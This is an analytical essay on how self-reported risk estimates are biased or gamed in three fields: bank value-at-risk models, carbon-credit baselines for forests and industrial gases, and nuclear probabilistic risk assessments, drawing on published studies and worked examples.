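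### Whether banks report less risk when capital is scarce

One bank's behaviour in a crisis doesn't show how common gaming is. Begley and colleagues looked for it among some of the largest banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. They collected VaR figures and exceptions from 2002 to 2013, for a total of 497 bank-quarters (a bank-quarter is one bank in one quarter).

They counted exceptions rather than comparing reported VaR, since an honest bank with risky positions should report a high VaR. A bank with an accurate model has a 1 percent chance of an exception each day, however risky its positions are, which averages 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. The number of exceptions at an honest bank should therefore not depend on its capital.

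When a bank's equity capital (the money its owners have at stake) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during the quarter. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for anything that affected all banks in the same quarter. If losses were normally distributed, setting VaR about 18 percent too low would produce the same increase, from 0.63 to 1.80 expected exceptions. This conversion is rough, because large losses are more common in real markets than a normal distribution implies, but a bank that can choose its model could easily understate VaR by that much.

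Begley and colleagues also found that the pattern was stronger when a bank had more to gain, either because trading made up more of its business or because its share price had recently done badly, which makes it harder to raise capital from investors. The pattern was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so reported VaR was least informative when supervisors most needed it.

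A bad model could also explain much of this by causing both the losses that reduce a bank's capital and the exceptions that follow. Controlling for lasting differences between banks does not rule out that explanation, because a model that worked in 2005 could fail in 2008.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring a higher multiplier and new compliance costs. A bank with five has already incurred many of these costs, so it has less to lose from understating its VaR, but its model is probably of similar quality. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it, and the link between low capital and exceptions was also stronger there.

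This is good evidence that incentives matter, and it reveals a weakness in the rule, because a bank that has just failed the test has less reason to be careful. But exceptions were so rare outside the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 that most banks near the threshold must have been there because of the crisis. The result is therefore stronger evidence of how banks behaved under extreme stress than of how they behave in ordinary years.

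Reported VaR should rise after a volatile period, but Begley and colleagues found that it rose less at banks with little capital. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) examined the models themselves in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* and conclude that banks with less capital tend to choose less conservative methods. Banks with a less conservative simulation method also had more actual market risk while reporting less of it to their regulators.

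The conference draft, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova's *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, estimates how much each choice matters. It covers 17 banks from 2002 to 2019 and compares three decisions that the rules left to them:

| Choice | Effect on reported VaR |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation instead of another method | 10% higher |
| Scaling up a one-day VaR instead of calculating ten-day VaR directly | 13% higher |
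| More past data than the required one year | 50% higher |

The length of the data matters most because a single year may contain no bad market. At the end of a calm year, a bank that uses only the minimum one year of data will find few large price falls to apply to its positions, while a bank that looks back five years may find a crash. If using more data raises the reported figure by 50 percent, a bank that keeps to the minimum would report about a third less. All of these choices complied with the rules. In the draft, the lower figures led to frequent exceptions and penalties only when markets were very volatile, so backtesting did little to discourage them for most of the period.

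Banks with little equity were on average 30 percent less likely to make what Mariathasan and colleagues call conservative choices. Two of the three results fit gaming, since these banks were less likely to use Monte Carlo simulation or extra data, both of which raise VaR. But they were also less likely to calculate ten-day VaR directly, even though in this sample the direct calculation gave a lower figure than the shortcut and so would have saved capital. The banks may have expected the shortcut to save capital, since standard theory suggests that it understates risk in bad markets, but the result still weakens the case that they picked methods for their effect on capital.

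Banks may also have ordinary reasons for their choices. Historical simulation is simpler than Monte Carlo and requires no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution, and many banks have switched to it. The draft also finds that banks' choices have become more alike over time. A bank that copies its competitors has less room to choose a model for its own advantage, but if all banks use similar models, they will also miss the same risks. The draft does not give fully independent support to the earlier result, because it studies the same banks as Begley and colleagues over a longer period.

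A study of German bank loans provides independent support. Banks may also use internal models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and the more likely default is, the more capital a loan requires. German banks moved their loans to this model-based system in stages from 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) therefore compares loans whose capital requirements depended on a model with loans whose requirements did not. It concludes that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain underreported it more.

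An earlier version of their paper also compared the models' risk estimates with the interest rates that banks charged. Loans under the model-based system had lower reported risk but higher interest rates, and they defaulted more often. Sincere optimism would not explain this well, because a bank that thought a borrower was safer would have little reason to charge more. According to Mariathasan and colleagues, Plosser and Santos (2018) used a similar test and found that banks with a lot of debt relative to their capital tended to reduce their capital requirements with risk estimates that contained little information about loan prices.

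### Signs that banks overstate their risk

If banks usually understated VaR, they should usually have too many exceptions. The figures that Begley and colleagues collected show the opposite for most years:

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |

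Before the crisis, banks had about a seventh of the exceptions that accurate models would have produced, and afterwards about a quarter. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found an even larger gap at the six largest Canadian banks. Over 7,354 trading days, they should have had about 74 exceptions but had only two, a difference too large to be luck. The paper's explanations include extreme caution and a failure to allow enough for diversification, which reduces risk because losses in one part of a bank tend to coincide with gains in another. A bank that adds up the VaR of its trading desks, as if they would all have their worst day together, will report a VaR that is too high.

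These results suggest that banks do not always report as little risk as they can. A bank that overstates its VaR holds capital it does not need, and its multiplier is the same whether it has no exceptions or four. Some banks apparently cared more about avoiding their supervisors' attention than about reducing their capital, or did not put much effort into making their models accurate.

But a bank can have too few exceptions and still adjust its VaR when it needs capital. If a desk's true VaR is $10 million, a bank might normally report $14 million. If it then runs short of capital and switches to a model that reports $11 million, it will still have fewer exceptions than expected. Correcting an overstatement is not gaming, but the bank's need for capital has changed the number. The research on low capital measures how reported VaR changes with the incentive to lower it, so it is compatible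 with banks being too cautious on average.

Calm markets also make a model look better than it is. VaR depends on past data, so it stays too high for a while after markets become quieter and too low after they become more volatile. This lag can produce many exceptions without any gaming. If losses are normally distributed, a market only 18 percent more volatile than a bank's model assumes is enough to produce 1.52 exceptions a quarter, the average for 2007 to 2009. Volatility rose by far more than that during the crisis, so the high average in those years is poor evidence of gaming, and bad models may well account for most of it. The stronger evidence is that banks short of capital had more exceptions than other banks in the same quarter, and that the number jumped at the line between the zones.

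Exceptions rose again in 2025, and JPMorgan's capital multiplier went up. A higher multiplier makes a bank hold more capital after its model has performed badly, whatever the reason. To find the reason, supervisors have to look at what the bank could have chosen instead, including the models it tried and rejected, which a count of exceptions doesn't show.

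## Choosing the baseline: carbon credits

Nobody can observe a carbon project's baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without the project. A project can therefore overstate its benefit for decades without any event revealing the error, whereas a bank that understates its value-at-risk will probably have too many exceptions sooner or later.

### How developers calculate credits

Most kinds of project use some version of this formula:

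credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage − reserve

The developer can measure the project's own emissions. Leakage means emissions that the project pushes elsewhere, as when loggers shut out of a protected forest cut trees in the next valley. The reserve, which matters mainly for forests, consists of credits that the developer may not sell, in case a fire or a change of government later undoes the benefit. The baseline has to come from an argument about what would have happened without the project.

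A project is additional if it would not have happened without the money from selling credits. Suppose an investor would have built a wind farm anyway. The wind farm may well replace power from coal, but it would have done so without credits, so it deserves none. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, express this as a factor *A* between 0 and 1:

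real benefit = *A* × (baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage)

Much of the research concerns projects that protect tropical forests, known as REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation). Under Verra's older rules, a developer chose a reference area that was supposed to face similar pressures to the project, and measured how fast forest had disappeared there in the past. The developer then forecast how much forest the project area would lose, using anything from a historical average to a computer simulation. Of the four methods Verra had approved, two required the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation to be within 10 percent of the range in the project area, one allowed 20 percent, and one set no limit. The developer therefore had discretion over the reference area, the model and the method.

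### A worked example

Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares of forest. The rates of forest loss below are medians from *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The matched control is unprotected forest that independent researchers chose because it resembled the project.

| | Forest lost per year | Hectares lost per year |
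|---|---|---|
| Developer's reference area | 0.69% | 690 |
| Matched control | 0.41% | 410 |
| Project | 0.26% | 260 |

If the developer uses the reference area as its baseline, it receives credit for saving 690 − 260 = 430 hectares a year. The matched control gives an independent estimate of 410 − 260 = 150 hectares a year. Dividing the credited benefit by the independent estimate gives an over-crediting ratio of 430/150, or about 2.9.

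In this example, a baseline that is 68 percent too high makes the credits 187 percent too high. Credits depend on the difference between two numbers, so a moderate error in one of them can be large compared with the difference. The relative error grows as the real benefit shrinks. If the project had lost 400 hectares instead of 260, it would have saved 10 hectares and received credit for 290, which is 29 times the real saving.

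Optimistic choices elsewhere in the formula multiply the error. Developers convert hectares into tonnes by estimating how much carbon each hectare holds, and Probst and colleagues cite a study of 12 projects whose estimates were 23 to 30 percent above the values in the scientific literature. Deductions for leakage also look small. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75 projects deducted about 7 percent on average, whereas one review of the forest sector put average leakage at about 40 percent (estimates ranged from −10 to 100 percent). If the project in the example overestimated its carbon by 25 percent and deducted 7 percent for leakage when actual leakage was 40 percent, the ratio would rise from 2.9 to about 5.5.

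The three medians come from different groups of projects, 36 for the project rate and 17 for the other two, so the example illustrates the mechanism rather than a typical project. It also leaves out the forecasting model, which usually raised the baseline further. In the 17 projects with complete data, developers claimed to have saved a median of 0.95 percent of the forest a year, while the independent estimate was 0.18 percent.

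### What independent evaluations found

Independent researchers cannot observe the baseline either, but they have hindsight and do not earn money from the credits. Some pair each patch of project forest with an unprotected patch in the same country and type of ecosystem that has a similar elevation, slope, travel time to the nearest town and past forest loss. They then compare how much forest each lost after the project began. Others build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose past deforestation closely followed the project's. The comparison areas go through much the same changes in government and crop prices as the project, and these changes cannot be built into a forecast.

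Swinfield and colleagues combined six such evaluations, covering 44 projects, almost half of the REDD+ projects that had issued credits by 2020. According to the average estimates, 36 of the 44 reduced deforestation, though the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. The other eight lost more forest than their controls, and the difference was statistically significant in one. All but three of the 44 claimed a larger benefit than the evaluations supported.

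The mean over-crediting ratio was 4.1 (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 7.0). The aggregate ratio, calculated from all the projects' claims added together, was 10.7 (5.4 to 26.5). The two differ partly because the mean gives every project the same weight, while a few very large claims dominate the aggregate. Without the nine biggest issuers, the aggregate ratio was about 4.0. The aggregate also includes the eight projects with no measured benefit, which the mean leaves out because a ratio makes no sense for them individually.

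Because of the regressional effect, the biggest issuers would tend to have inflated baselines even if nobody cheated. A buyer who picks a credit at random therefore tends to do worse than one who picks a project at random.

Many of the projects still did some good. Julia Jones, one of Swinfield's co-authors, said in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". A literature review, *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), cites an evaluation in which 40 projects cut deforestation by 47 percent compared with similar forest, but saved little forest in absolute terms. If a 100,000-hectare forest would otherwise lose 0.3 percent of its area a year, a project that halves the loss saves only 150 hectares a year.

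*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls to evaluate 52 projects in 12 countries. It estimated that real reductions backed 13.2 percent of the tradable credits and that 19 percent of projects met their reported targets. Some projects had several sites. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre that took part, reported that 21 of the 66 sites lost significantly less forest than expected and 11 lost more. Results were better in Brazil and Africa. In Colombia, most projects claimed a risk of deforestation more than ten times the researchers' estimate.

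Tang's figure implies that developers issued about 7.6 credits for each real tonne. Probst and colleagues estimate that about 25 percent of avoided-deforestation credits were real, or 4 credits per real tonne. The estimates range from 4 to almost 11, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The three estimates are also not fully independent, because Swinfield and colleagues included Tang's results and the main studies that Probst and colleagues used.

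### Reference areas, forecasts and the choice of method

Swinfield and colleagues also tried to find the source of the excess. For 17 projects, they could trace the reference area from maps in the project documents. These areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with, and both differences are usually associated with faster deforestation. One project in Peru used a reference area just outside its boundary. The average travel time to a town with healthcare was about 14 hours from the reference area and 25 hours from the project. Forest covered 78 percent of the reference area and 95 percent of the project.

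Median forest loss was 0.69 percent a year in the reference areas and 0.41 percent in the matched controls, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the paper's methods section, the reference areas' rate also covers the years before the project, while the controls' rate covers the years during it. Some of the difference could therefore come from a general fall in deforestation rather than a poor choice of reference areas.

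To divide up the excess, the researchers began with the independent estimate for these 17 projects and replaced one ingredient at a time with the developer's version:

| Change to the calculation | Forest saved per year | Share of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18% | |
| Use the developer's figure for forest loss inside the project | 0.20% | +2% |
| Use the developer's reference area instead of matched controls | 0.64% | +57% |
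| Assume the developer's maps show less loss in the reference area | 0.35% | −37% |
| Use the developer's forecast | 0.95% | +78% |

The −37 percent is a guess, because developers did not publish the loss they measured in their reference areas. The researchers assumed that the developers' maps would have shown 58 percent as much loss there as the independent map, as they typically did inside the projects. Without this assumption, the forecasts account for about 40 percent of the excess instead of 78 percent. With only 17 projects, most of the steps are not statistically significant on their own. It seems safe to conclude that reference areas and forecasts both mattered, but not to say which mattered more.

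The forecasts were often very poor. Developers can test a model by checking how well it reproduces past deforestation, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. West and colleagues cite an examination of nine projects in which the best score was 11.7 percent and three scored below 1 percent. The Suruí project in Brazil produced a better forecast by combining a properly tested model with the knowledge of the indigenous people who lived there. Its baseline was the only one of 12 in the Brazilian Amazon whose trend agreed with a later synthetic control. The project itself failed when illegal miners and cattle ranchers moved into the territory.

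Developers could also choose among the approved methods, and they tended to choose ones that gave them more credits, according to earlier research cited by Swinfield and colleagues. Swinfield's team found that most projects could have obtained a more credible figure by using another approved method, or the same one with different settings. For four projects, one of the approved methods gave results that did not differ significantly from the independent estimates.

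This resembles model shopping in banks, but the same amount of shopping does more damage. Suppose a developer can choose among five honestly estimated baselines, each with an independent error of 20 percent. The highest will on average be about 23 percent too high, a bias as large as a bank gets by picking the lowest of five VaR models. In the example above, that would raise the baseline from 410 hectares to about 505. The credited saving would rise from 150 to 245, which is more than 60 percent too high, and no later count of exceptions would reveal the error.

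### The dispute over satellite maps

Parts of the industry reject these findings. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) argues that an evaluation of 24 projects, published in *Science* that year by Thales West and others, contained calculation errors and unfairly condemned more than 100 projects. It also objects to the satellite data. Independent researchers mostly use global or regional maps of forest loss, while developers make their own local maps, which may detect clearings that the global ones miss.

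The objection makes sense, because a global map that misses the same share of deforestation in both areas still understates the project's benefit. If the map detected only half of all deforestation, the worked example would show a loss of 205 hectares in the control and 130 in the project, so the measured benefit would be 75 hectares instead of 150.

Swinfield and colleagues tested this on 36 projects by comparing the developers' figures for forest loss inside the project with those from a European Union map of tropical forests. The EU map showed more loss, with a median of 0.26 percent a year against the developers' 0.17. When the researchers counted only long-lasting clearance, the two sources did not differ significantly. At least for this map, the objection does not hold inside the projects. Nobody could repeat the test in the reference areas, because developers rarely publish figures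 for them.

The *Science* evaluation that Mitchard and colleagues criticised used a different map, Global Forest Change, which Swinfield's test did not cover. Evaluations that use the EU map do find larger benefits. Probst and colleagues compared two sets of estimates for the same 26 projects. West's studies, which did not use the EU map, implied that 10.5 percent of the credits were real, and a study that did use it implied 18.5 percent. The choice of map and the way the researchers picked controls may each explain part of that difference, but by either estimate most of the credits were not real. The two sets of estimates were only moderately correlated (*r* = 0.4), so they are a poor guide to which individual projects are good.

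An unmeasured difference between projects and controls could also bias the results. For instance, travel time to healthcare is only a rough proxy for how profitable it would be to clear the land. Swinfield and colleagues cite an analysis that found an unmeasured factor would need several times the influence of the strongest known one to account for the over-crediting. Both sides have some stake in the dispute. One of Mitchard's co-authors sat on a Verra advisory group, West is a co-author of the Swinfield paper, and several others on that team help run an initiative that promotes scientific methods in credit markets.

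### Results for other kinds of project

A project can receive too many credits in three main ways. The developer can inflate the baseline, enrol a site where nothing needed to change, or increase the harm so as to be paid for removing it. Forest protection projects mostly illustrate inflated baselines, and other kinds of project provide better evidence of the other two.

Probst and colleagues collected 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received 972 million carbon credits, about a fifth of all credits issued worldwide. They estimate that 812 million of these represented no real reduction in emissions.

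| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% | Plants produced more gas to destroy |
| Protecting tropical forest | 25% | Baselines too high |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% | Plants produced more gas to destroy |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Fuel savings overestimated |
| Wind power in China | 0% | Investors would probably have built the wind farms anyway |
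| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% | Owners enrolled forests that they were already logging lightly |

Where the underlying studies found no statistically significant benefit, Probst and colleagues recorded the benefit as zero. This is harsher than the evidence supports, because the studies could have missed a small real effect. On the other hand, most of the studies examined only some of the possible errors, and few checked for leakage.

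Developers can miscalculate the number of credits even without forecasting the distant future, as cookstove projects show. These projects give households stoves that burn less wood, and the credits depend on how much people use them. In a randomised trial of one approved project in India, 96 of 187 households received a new stove. Those households used about as much firewood as the households without one, and 40 percent of them kept using their old stove. Many developers rely on occasional surveys to measure stove use, and people may give the answer they think the developer wants.

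### Forests that needed no change

California lets large polluters meet part of their obligations with credits from American forests. An owner who enrols a forest receives many of the credits at the start, for the difference between the carbon the forest holds and a baseline that represents typical logging. A lower baseline means more credits. The state prevents unrealistic claims by not allowing the baseline to fall below "common practice", the average for similar forests in the region.

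*Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that this average mixed very different forests. In one region in the north of the state, Douglas fir forest holds about 122 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, tanoak 192 and ponderosa pine 60. An owner of tanoak forest can exceed the regional average without doing anything. Almost all of the region's projects were in its wettest, most carbon-rich part.

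Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose half of a region's forest holds 150 tonnes per acre and the other half 50, so the average is 100. An owner with 150 tonnes and no plans to log can collect 50 credits per acre for changing nothing. An owner with 50 tonnes would get no credits, so they stay out. The average is accurate for the region but wrong for nearly everyone who enrols. If owners joined at random and could also lose credits for being below the average, the errors would cancel out.

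Badgley and colleagues recalculated the credits of 65 projects using averages for forests with similar tree species. They concluded that 29 percent of the credits were excess, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 20 to 38 percent. That comes to about 30 million tonnes, worth some $410 million.

Their 29 percent is much lower than the 100 percent implied by Probst's table, but the two figures measure different things. Badgley and colleagues corrected the regional average and otherwise accepted the state's rules. The studies behind Probst's figure tested whether owners changed how they managed their forests. The larger study covered 90 projects and found that, overall, they had not. Enrolled land had already been logged less than average for decades. Some investment companies logged less after enrolling, but other owners logged more.

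### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce the waste gas HFC-23. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying it could earn 11,700 credits. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016) reported that destruction cost less than €1 per credit and that credits peaked at more than €24 in 2008. Destroying a tonne of the gas therefore cost less than €12,000 and, at the peak price, brought in about €280,000.

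Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, describe three credit projects at two Russian sites that made both HCFC-22 and SF₆, a gas used in electrical equipment. Two of the projects at first had safeguards against earning credits by producing extra waste gas. In June 2011 they dropped the safeguards, backdating the change to January 2010. Their waste gas rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011, to levels never reached before. The third project never had such safeguards, and its waste gas also rose well above past levels.

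Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, not from more production, and the outside auditor did not object. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF₆ at one plant rose from 2 percent of the useful output to 16.9 percent. Kollmuss and colleagues report an estimate of 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 percent of those issued while no safeguards applied.

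The plants destroyed most of the extra gas, so it did little direct damage. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the harm came from the buyers, who could emit more for every credit they bought. In principle, Russia had to give up one of its own emission allowances for each credit it issued. But it had far more allowances than it needed, because its industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed.

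A similar programme for developing countries, the Clean Development Mechanism, had a more complicated outcome. Its rules gave each HFC-23 plant a fixed baseline, calculated from its highest annual output and its lowest rate of waste in the years up to 2004. The United Nations had announced the programme in 2003, so plants had time to raise their output and thus their baselines, and there is evidence that they did. But demand for HCFC-22 kept growing. If a plant had a baseline of 250 tonnes of HFC-23 a year and growth later raised its waste to 375, it would destroy all 375 tonnes but receive credit for only 250.

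*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) covers 12 such plants in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013. It concludes that the plants' uncredited reductions probably came close to balancing the credits they received without reducing emissions. This result also depends on an unobservable baseline, the amount of HFC-23 the plants would have emitted without the programme. The projections behind it put total emissions from developing countries between 2002 and 2013 at between 84,000 and 145,000 tonnes. The balance was possible only because destroying HFC-23 is so cheap that a plant could profit while receiving no credit for a third of its effort, which few other projects could do.

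If Munnings and colleagues are right, the plants gamed their baselines, but the total was still roughly correct because the rules were conservative enough to offset the gaming.

### How much of the over-crediting is gaming

The Russian plants provide the clearest evidence. The same factories, with the same equipment, began to produce far more waste when waste became valuable. Honest error would not explain an increase that began when a new rule took effect. Probst and colleagues describe two plants in the Clean Development Mechanism that produced less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it.

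In California, about 90 percent of the baselines were at or within 5 percent of the lowest value the state allowed. If owners had estimated what they would otherwise have logged, their baselines should have varied much more. The clustering is good evidence that they chose baselines to earn more credits. But Badgley and colleagues stress that their estimate of the excess credits does not depend on anyone's intentions, and some owners may have benefited without realising it. The state's crude averages allowed the excess, which became large because of the forests owners chose to enrol.

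The evidence on tropical forests is harder to interpret. Errors in favour of the developer in 41 of 44 projects cannot be chance, and developers' tendency to pick methods that give more credits looks like gaming. But the rules let developers assume that past deforestation would continue, so if deforestation slowed across a region, every baseline there would be too high. People who work to protect forests may also sincerely overestimate the danger to them. Swinfield and colleagues did not test whether over-crediting increased with the price of credits, which would help to separate these explanations. They identified which steps of the calculation went wrong, but a developer could have deliberately or carelessly chosen a reference area that is too easy to reach.

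Better tools should fix most of the problem if developers made honest mistakes with poor ones, but if developers were trying to get more credits, they will turn to whatever choices remain, such as how they estimate leakage or the carbon in each hectare. Verra's newer rules no longer let developers choose the reference area and instead set the baseline from the average for a whole jurisdiction. Swinfield and colleagues warn that jurisdictions may then enrol just when they expect deforestation to fall.

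## Leaving failures out of the sum: nuclear risk assessment

A reactor's core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of the accidents that analysts have thought of and chosen to include. A mistake about one of these accidents can raise or lower the sum, but leaving an accident out can only lower it. An incomplete probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) therefore tends to favour the plant's owner even if its analysts were honest, which makes deliberate gaming hard to identify.

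### How a PRA adds up accidents

Analysts start with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, a flood or the loss of outside electricity, which disturbs the plant and could damage the core if nothing responded to it. They then draw an event tree of what could happen next. After a pipe breaks, the reactor has to shut down, pumps have to replace the lost cooling water, and another system has to keep removing heat from the fuel. The tree branches at each step into success and failure, and some of its paths end in core damage.

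The probability of failure at each branch usually comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) lists reasons why an emergency pump might not work, including a faulty control switch, too little power and a valve that fails to open. Suppose these have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 percent each time the plant needs the pump. Any one of them would stop the pump, so it fails about 1 percent of the time.

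To get the frequency of a path, analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event, *f*, by the probability *p* that all the failures on the path follow. The CDF is the sum over every path that damages the core:

CDF = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*p*ₙ

Suppose a certain pipe in a plant breaks once in 100 years. The plant has two pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100, and either pump alone can supply enough water. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. The reactor fails to shut down 1 time in 100,000, which always damages the core, and long-term cooling fails 1 time in 10,000.

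| Path after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor does not shut down | 0.01 × 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Both pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.0001 | 1 |
| The pumps work but long-term cooling fails | 0.01 × 0.0001 | 1 |
| Total | | 2.1 |

A real PRA repeats this on an enormous scale. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes the PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, which has more than 200 initiating events, 309 event trees, 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation. According to the paper, only highly specialised experts can attempt to understand such models fully. Even an expert will find it easier to check what is in the model than to notice what is missing.

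### When failures share a cause

The figure of 1 in 10,000 for the two pumps is right only if they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several safety systems fail. For example, a mechanic might fit the wrong part to both pumps, or a flood might reach both.

Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both. A shared cause then stops both pumps 1 time in 1,000. Each pump also fails for its own reasons 9 times in 1,000, and sometimes these failures coincide:

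P(both fail) = 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

This is about 1 in 925 instead of 1 in 10,000. In the pipe-break example, the total rises from about 2 to about 12 per million reactor-years, although neither pump has become less reliable. Adding pumps would barely help:

| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
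| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes one of the earliest estimates. General Electric calculated in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. It assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years, and that these failures would be independent. If a tenth of the failures had shared a cause, the answer would have been about 1 in 1,000.

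Modern analysts allow for common causes, and the Leibstadt model has 350 groups of components that could fail together. But analysts have to estimate what share of failures have a common cause, and a single plant rarely has enough failures to check the estimate. The two pumps fail together about 1 time in 480 if the share is 20 percent and about 1 time in 1,700 if it is 5 percent, so an analyst who chooses the lower share cuts the estimated chance of a joint failure by about 70 percent.

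Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the usual method has a downward bias built into it. Analysts multiply the rate of initiating events, λ, by the long-run share of time that the plant's protections are out of action, *u*. This assumes that the protections are as likely to be working when an event arrives as at any other time. If they are not, the correct formula has another term:

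CDF = λ*u* + the average covariance between the event rate and the protections being out of action

Suppose a severe storm comes once in 10 years and backup power is unavailable 1 percent of the time. The usual method multiplies these rates and gives one dangerous coincidence in 1,000 years. If storms also flood the generators, so that backup power is unavailable in 10 percent of storms, the correct figure is one in 100 years. Wortman and colleagues reason that an initiating event can break a safety system but never repairs a broken one, so the term the usual method omits cannot be negative and the method always gives too low a core damage frequency (CDF). They add that nobody can measure the bias from operating records.

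An operator that does its maintenance in the calm season will have more equipment working when the storms arrive, which makes the extra term smaller and could make it negative. Analysts can also build the dependence into the model by drawing a separate event tree for floods and counting the flooded equipment as failed. But they can do this only if they realise that the water could reach the equipment, so the bias remains wherever they have missed a dependence.

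### Assumptions that lowered the result

American plant owners sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a PRA of each plant in the 1990s. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, compared the assumptions in them with what had happened at the plants. Its engineer Lochbaum (2000), in *Failing the Grade*, objected to six of them:

| What the analysts assumed | Lochbaum's evidence against it |
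|---|---|
| Plants meet all safety requirements | Owners reported more than 1,000 violations every year from 1987 to 1997 |
| Designs have no faults | Owners reported 3,540 design errors from 1985 to 1994, almost one a day |
| Equipment does not wear out with age | In 1986 an eroded pipe burst at a plant in Virginia and killed four workers |
| The vessel that holds the core never breaks | The Yankee Rowe plant closed in 1992 because its vessel had become brittle |
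| Workers make few serious mistakes | Human performance accounted for 5 to 8 percent of the risk in PRAs, but over 90 percent of the significance of 20 real events |
| Only damage to the core matters | An accident in a pool of spent fuel could also release a lot of radioactive material |

Most of this evidence doesn't show how far off the CDFs were, because many violations and design errors have little effect on safety. The two figures for human performance are also hard to compare. Researchers chose the 20 events because something had already gone wrong, and mistakes are probably more common in such events than in the full range of possible accidents.

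Leaving out design faults is harder to defend. When the NRC's chairman asked about it in 1999, the agency's head of research called it a recognised weakness. He said that a plant either has a design problem or doesn't, so it isn't "the sort of thing you can deal with in a probabilistic manner". But leaving design faults out in effect gave them a probability of zero, when analysts could have used the error reports to estimate how often a safety system has a hidden fault.

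In one case Lochbaum estimates the size of the effect. An analysis of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania assumed that workers would start to restore cooling as soon as the spent fuel pool reached 125°F. Two engineers pointed out that the plant had no instruments showing workers the pool's temperature, but the assumption stayed. Lochbaum thinks it lowered the calculated probability by a factor of at least 10. The NRC had commissioned the analysis, so an owner's wish for a low number doesn't explain the mistake.

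Owners also had a lot of discretion in how they did a PRA, because the NRC had no formal standard at the time. The Callaway plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas were built from the same blueprints. Yet according to their owners' PRAs, a flood in the same room was 10 times less likely to damage the core at Wolf Creek, and a small pipe break 20 times less likely. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was at first 13 times as likely to have an accident, according to the PRAs, as Sequoyah, which had the same owner and design. After recalculations, it was only twice as likely. Professional societies have since published a standard for PRAs, which should have made such comparisons more consistent.

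Analysts have also filled some of the gaps, often after an accident or a surprising study. Siu and colleagues report that analysts developed detailed fire models after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. A French study around 1990 found that a plant's CDF while shut down or running at low power could, in some conditions, be comparable to its CDF at full power. The NRC then commissioned similar studies of two American plants. These corrections suggest good faith, but they also mean that earlier CDFs unintentionally left out major risks. More gaps probably remain. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that the agency's own models failed to capture 30 percent of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010.

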